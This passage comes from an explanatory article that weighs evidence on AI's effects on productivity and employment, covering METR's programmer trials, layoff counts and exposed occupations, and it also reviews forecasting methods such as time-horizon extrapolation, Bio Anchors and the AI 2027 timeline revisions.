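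The choice of tasks may also have made AI look less useful. A participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that neat, well-scoped tasks seemed suitable for the trial, while large, open-ended ones were harder to write up. The participant left out the open-ended tasks, even though AI might have saved more time on them.

#### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February. It covered more than 800 tasks, and 10 of the original programmers took part again:

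| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, original programmers | Late 2025, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Task time with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results alone don't prove that AI had begun to save time. METR thinks it had, and that the trial underestimates the savings because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

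This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of her time. If she submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

Agents also made working time harder to measure, because programmers often worked on something else while the agents ran. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

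*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports a pilot with a different design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them each eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is rapid progress between two models released in the same year, but on a task with an exact score. The pilot also doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

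*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* describes a growing feeling among programmers that AI now speeds them up by at least 50%. They may be right, but participants in the 2025 trial also believed AI had sped them up, when it had actually slowed them down.

### Trials in other occupations

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked without AI, and each of the others used one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7. AI raised average earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, because people worked faster and got better grades.

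The gain was $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but only $0.34 on tasks that involved several steps with other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference is probably because the models in the trial were text chatbots with little access to tools. Current agents can operate software, so the gap may be smaller now. Ambiguity doesn't explain the difference, since writing a strategy report is arguably more ambiguous than making a chart.

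Merali also estimates that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people took to complete tasks by 8%. At that rate, halving the time would take about eight years, whereas METR's time horizons double in months. Newer models produced better work on their own, but people did no better work with them than with older models. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work was good enough. If so, benchmark scores can rise for years without much benefit to the people who use the models.

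*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI would let workers at a British financial technology company do another occupation's work as well as the people who normally do it. With AI, marketing staff nearly matched professional writers at coming up with article ideas, according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*. But expertise still mattered when they wrote the articles, and people from the occupations most distant from writing gained little from AI.

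Coming up with ideas is the more open-ended part of the job, so this result also counts against the simple rule that AI helps only with clear tasks. People without experience may have struggled with the writing because they couldn't tell which of the AI's suggestions were good. A company that replaced its writers with cheaper staff using AI would lose the writers' ability to judge those suggestions.

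*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) found that, among people preparing for a negotiation exercise without AI, those with more negotiating experience prepared better. This wasn't true among people who had AI. The researchers scored preparation by how much of the case each person identified, which a model can help with by reading the documents. They didn't specifically recruit professional negotiators, and preparing is different from deciding when to make a concession.

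### More code, but not much more software

Company records also show that AI can speed up one part of a job without speeding up the whole job much. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, the amount of code rose 30%, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and product features didn't change significantly. New code took 49% longer to get through review, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often.

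A study of more than 100,000 programmers by researchers at MIT and Wharton found an even larger difference. Agents that work alongside the programmer increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since AI can write ten lines where one would do. A 20% increase in releases would still be large for most industries.

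Review takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether the code does what the company needs. The delays may arise because AI's code isn't good enough to use unchecked, or because companies have kept a review process from when people wrote all the code. The Harvard researchers found no significant link between AI use and total employment at these companies.

### Employment in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, as 178,000 people left the labour force. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs. Those losses probably had little to do with AI. With less immigration and more retirements, the economy also needs few new jobs to keep unemployment low. So far in 2026, employers have added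 an average of 70,000 jobs a month, up from 9,700 in 2025, even though AI improved a great deal. These figures don't rule out losses in particular occupations.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a labour force of about 170 million. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count excludes jobs that companies never advertised or left empty when someone quit. The count may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since blaming AI can make a company look better than admitting to weak sales.

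The number of planned job cuts that companies attribute to AI also changes quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). AI's capabilities didn't fall by 97% between May and October as the count did, so these numbers are a poor guide to what AI can do.

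#### Exposed occupations

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do or help with much of its work. Comparing exposed occupations with others can reveal effects that don't appear in the national figures, but estimates of the size of these effects differ between studies.

An August 2026 Stanford study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Goldman found a much weaker relationship across occupations as a whole. In the United States, Canada and France, an exposure of 10% was associated with employment growth 0.1 percentage points lower a year. But US call centres employed 39% fewer people than their earlier trend implied.

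The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and found that AI had little effect on jobs. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of firms using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of other firms. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that made cuts said AI had played a major part. The comparison could hide some losses, because firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster.

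The Stanford and OECD results can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, and a firm can hire fewer graduates without reducing its total staff. The OECD also found some sign of this. Among employers who said AI had contributed to staff cuts, 47% said inexperienced workers were hit harder, and 9% said the opposite.

If AI is best at well-specified work, it would make sense for it to affect junior staff first, since a senior colleague has often already specified their work. But interest rates and earlier over-hiring could also have reduced graduate recruitment. Goldman also sees weak employment in marketing and graphic design, as well as in customer service. A logo has no single correct design, but a client can tell at a glance whether they like it, so how quickly someone can judge the result may matter more for these jobs than how clear the request was.

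### Why adoption might lag behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that reorganising work takes much longer than improving models, which is a reason to expect small effects at this stage even if AI is very capable. In software, models have improved quickly, and companies have turned them into coding agents. Programmers at first let these agents write code freely, and later adopted more careful methods. Narayanan speculates that companies might eventually write their own software instead of buying it, but he said in July 2026 that this kind of reorganisation had not really begun.

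In the Harvard study, which fits this account, 95% of the companies had introduced coding agents, but people still wrote more than three quarters of the review comments. Narayanan thinks AI will fail as a "drop-in replacement" for workers, just as electric generators failed as one for steam engines.

If he is right, slow adoption is poor evidence that AI models lack ability unless we can rule out the other causes of delay. Electric motors could have powered a modern factory decades before most owners built one.

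The comparison with electricity may also become less apt as AI improves. An electric motor couldn't work out where in the factory it should go, but an agent that handled ambiguity well could read a company's documents, ask colleagues about their unwritten rules and fit into the existing organisation, as a new employee does. Companies wouldn't have to redesign the work first, so such agents might spread much faster than earlier tools, though laws, liability and customers' preferences could still delay them. The café agent in Stockholm shows that agents can't yet be left to work this way, so Narayanan's account fits current AI better than it might fit later systems.

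Businesses are adopting AI somewhat faster than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of US workplaces use it, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. A workplace counts as a user if it uses AI for any business function, so this figure doesn't show how many have reorganised their work.

### Two explanations for small effects

Small employment effects could mean that AI can't do most of the work, or that it can but firms haven't reorganised to use it yet. If AI could do 20% of all work, but firms had reorganised enough to use only a twentieth of that ability, it would replace 1% of work. It would also replace 1% if it could do only 2% of work and firms used half of that ability. Employment figures roughly reflect the share of work AI can do multiplied by the share of that ability firms use, so we can't work out either share from them alone.

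Even that result is hard to see, because AI also creates work. *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Goldman estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was removing about 25,000 US jobs a month by replacing people and adding 9,000 by making them more productive. Separately, data-centre construction has raised employment in exposed building trades to 319,000 above its usual trend since 2022. This increase reflects how much companies are spending on AI and is almost no evidence of what AI can do.

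Tests that give the work directly to an agent do not depend on whether employers have adopted AI. The best agent scored about 16% on the Remote Labor Index, and all six models in Hong's test failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These results suggest that lack of ability is a large part of the explanation. The 39% shortfall in call-centre employment suggests that employment can fall well before an industry has had decades to reorganise, although the shortfall may have other causes too.

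A recession would be a harsher test, because companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs due to automation, according to research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs described in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If firms already have AI that can do the work but are slow to change, the next downturn should bring unusually large job losses in exposed occupations, and most of those jobs should not return when demand recovers. If AI can't do the work, firms that cut too many people will have to hire them back.

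## Turning the evidence into a forecast, and where forecasts go wrong

Employment figures record the effects of AI only after they have happened, so people who want a date usually extend a trend in capability. With time horizons, the calculation is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Going from the 16-minute horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's records to a 40-hour working week would take a 150-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings (log₂ 150). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it recently has on METR's tasks, that takes 26 months. If it doubles every 12 months, it takes 87 months, or more than seven years. Both rates are only illustrations, because the first comes from cleaner tasks than the ones OpenAI's researchers hand out and the second is a round number.

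OpenAI's records aren't enough to tell which rate is closer. By the rough calculation from its published success rates, the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold between March and October. At that pace it would double about every 19 months, and a 40-hour horizon would be more than 11 years away. The 50% horizon in the same records doubled every five months, and at that pace would grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to 40 hours in 21 months. Choosing 80% instead of 50% therefore delays the forecast date by more than nine years.

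### A fixed gap and a growing gap

By Naam's rule of thumb, benchmark scores imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models, 33 times longer than the one in its records. How much this gap delays automation depends on whether real work improves as fast as benchmark tasks:

| Target | Benchmark tasks (9 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months) | Real work (16 minutes now, doubling every 3.6 months) | Real work (16 minutes now, doubling every 12 months) |
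|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 8 months | 26 months | 87 months |
| 2,000 hours, about a year of work | 28 months | 46 months | 154 months |

If agents improve at the same rate on benchmarks and at real work, they reach any target in real work 18 months after they reach it on benchmarks. If they improve more slowly at real work, the delay is 79 months for a week-long task and 126 months for a year-long one. Evidence that agents are 33 times worse at real work therefore supports a delay of 18 months, but arguing for a delay of a decade also requires evidence that they improve more slowly at it.

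The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach a 40-hour horizon in 19 months instead of 26, and it would become infinite after 36 months. Some forecasters expect this kind of acceleration, perhaps because a two-year project needs few skills that a one-year project doesn't. But fast trends can also end. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028.

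### No scale with equal steps

To say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Someone who gets six out of ten mathematics questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

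Todd's benchmark forecasts ran into a related problem because percentage scores don't rise in a straight line. Suppose a model's odds of solving a task double with each release. If it started at 2%, its next scores would be 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%. Progress would seem to slow near the end even though the odds were still doubling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to solve this with the formula

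score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a benchmark with an α of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis objects that these steps are equal only because the index assumes this particular curve, and that other curves fit the data about as well.

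Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall trend. A bigger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. In 2024, companies began releasing models trained to reason at length, and researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's collection similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones. Both measures show progress accelerating in 2024, which may therefore be partly due to the same change in the tests, though Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

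Time horizons are also hard to read as a measure of capability. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If each extra minute were an equal gain in capability, that update would have added more than all previous AI research. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would look like exponential growth in the time horizon.

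These objections weaken claims about acceleration more than they weaken the extrapolation formula. A forecast of when agents will complete 40-hour tasks requires the trend to continue and the target to correspond to something people care about, but it doesn't require that each step in the trend is an equal gain in capability.

Measures can also disagree about whether there has been any progress at all. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, the measure leaves out whatever a model learns later from reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives figures from his post for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

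| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss but scores below both o1 and o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, also reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone who looked only at loss would have seen stagnation in years when time horizons grew quickly.

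### When tests run out

By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's range of tasks. If a test can't measure horizons above 16 hours, a model with a 20-hour horizon looks the same as one with a 200-hour horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between those two models is a year of progress.

Researchers can add harder tasks, but the new horizon will depend on which tasks they add. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's records was about two hours in October. A time horizon quoted for "AI" in late 2026 could therefore be thousands of times too high or too low for the work a reader has in mind.

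### Bio Anchors

Some forecasters extrapolate the inputs to AI instead of test results. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors" (Bio Anchors), Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train AI as capable as a person. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra made several guesses about how many calculations it would take to train human-level AI, some based on comparisons with the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

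In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten finds that most of the report's premises have held up. AI improved largely because companies used more computing, and Cotra was close on how much they would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But he thinks her date is about twenty years too late, mainly because she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%, or a tripling each year.

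Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of almost 70% a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers had been working directly on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, and she expected slower progress towards a broad goal that nobody could measure yet. Sceptics now reason in much the same way about ambiguous work, but here that reasoning made the forecast worse. Alexander's explanation is that matching the 2012 model had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while many remained for the most advanced AI.

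Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. How much the mistake matters depends on the other inputs. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than was available at the start:

| Growth in computing | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure | 18 years | 12 years |
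| 1.4-fold a year, if spending levels off | 46 years | 19 years |

The mistake throws the forecast off by six years if companies keep increasing their spending quickly, but by 27 years if they stop. (The trillion and the 1.4-fold rate are illustrations.) A forecast decades ahead therefore needs both inputs to be roughly right.

Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so Alexander can only compare Cotra's date with current opinion. He puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but the median expert in LEAP's survey gave 2050, so Bio Anchors might turn out to be less wrong than it looks.

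Outsiders also have trouble measuring these inputs. ITHome, citing Kaplan's post, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Someone who had assumed ten times as many would have credited computing power with improvements that came from better algorithms.

Future growth in computing is uncertain too. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that if events kept moving at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the scenario's rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

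### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their minds

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind AI 2027, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI was 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its forecasting model and METR found that AI had slowed programmers down. By November, early results from a new forecasting model had moved it to 2035. After news articles discussed the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) that their estimates had shifted gradually.

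Their next revisions were to forecasts for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised tasks and newly tested models had shown faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

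The longest 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours. Reaching a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, takes 10.4 doublings, and at four months each that would be autumn 2029. To get his date of mid-2028, Kokotajlo must assume that the doubling time gets shorter.

#### From time horizons to speed-ups

By August the group had decided that time horizons were a poor basis for the forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simple version works much like the first formula:

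months needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecast tracks uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive after 21 months, in spring 2028.

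The target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. METR's trial with programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though it used older models and the programmers withheld some tasks. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months.

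Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and revenue gave him similar dates. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before choosing his uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

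#### The November revision

The largest change came five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given even odds of arrival before 2029.

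They interpreted METR's findings as showing that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended the new trend in several ways. Extrapolating the level of automation at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's reported productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

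Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so they overlap a great deal. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models.

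If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold, at the top of the range Greenblatt predicted for the year. Other companies may be accelerating less than Anthropic, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. But a forecast that relies so heavily on one disputed number could easily move by years again.

The forecasters were reasonable to change their minds when they got new evidence, and it counts in their favour that they moved in both directions. The size of the changes shows how little we can learn from a single median date. Someone who planned around Lifland's August forecast of 2030 would have had to start again in November.

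### What forecasters still dispute

Even people who expect fast progress disagree about 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the date a lot. Greenblatt separately raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The two forecasts use different milestones, so they aren't directly comparable.

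One dispute is about which measurements show that a forecast is on track. Second Thoughts argues that the 65% score for AI 2027 came mainly from benchmarks, data centres and other measures that don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. The forecasters themselves estimated that uplift was at only 17% of what they had predicted, though revenue was at 80%. Revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast, according to a reply on behalf of AI 2027. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but uplift is more direct evidence of whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

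Time horizons also fell behind the original AI 2027 model, which implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours in May, and from there the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to reach three working weeks by the end of the year.

#### From programming to research

Forecasters with short timelines expect that once AI can program, it will soon take over the rest of AI research. Wiblin notes that programming is only part of this research, and that staff spend a shrinking share of their time on it as AI does more of the programming. Thomas Kwa of METR explains why producing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If half of a project's time goes to programming and AI can't speed up the other half, even instant programming would only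 double the pace.

The remaining work includes deciding which experiments are worth running, often called "research taste". The August update cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers. But on TASTE, where the only standard was expert opinion, Opus 5 did no better than chance. The difference could come from the kind of task or from TASTE's small size and noisy labels. Carrying out the TASTE proposals would help show which explanation is right.

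#### Whether the speed-up continues

If AI is now causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, better AI should speed up progress further. If the jump came mainly from a one-off change, such as a larger model, progress should settle at a steady rate or slow down. Anthropic's capability scores over the next year would help distinguish these explanations, especially if outsiders could see the scores of unreleased models. A pace that stayed at twice the old rate throughout 2027 would still be fast, but it would count against forecasts that depend on AI repeatedly speeding up its own development.

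Knowing how much computing went into each model would help too, because a company can speed up progress for a while by using more of it. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their agents.

Revenue needs similar care because combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined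 growth rises from 4.1-fold in the first year to 6.4-fold in the third. Todd's test is whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

#### The rate of improvement on messy work

Company records could show fairly soon whether AI is improving as fast at messy work as at clean tasks. The 80% horizon at OpenAI will be about 2 hours 40 minutes in October 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but 32 minutes if it doubles every 12 months. A fivefold difference should be visible even in noisy data if OpenAI tests the old and new models on the same requests and counts those with unclear outcomes.
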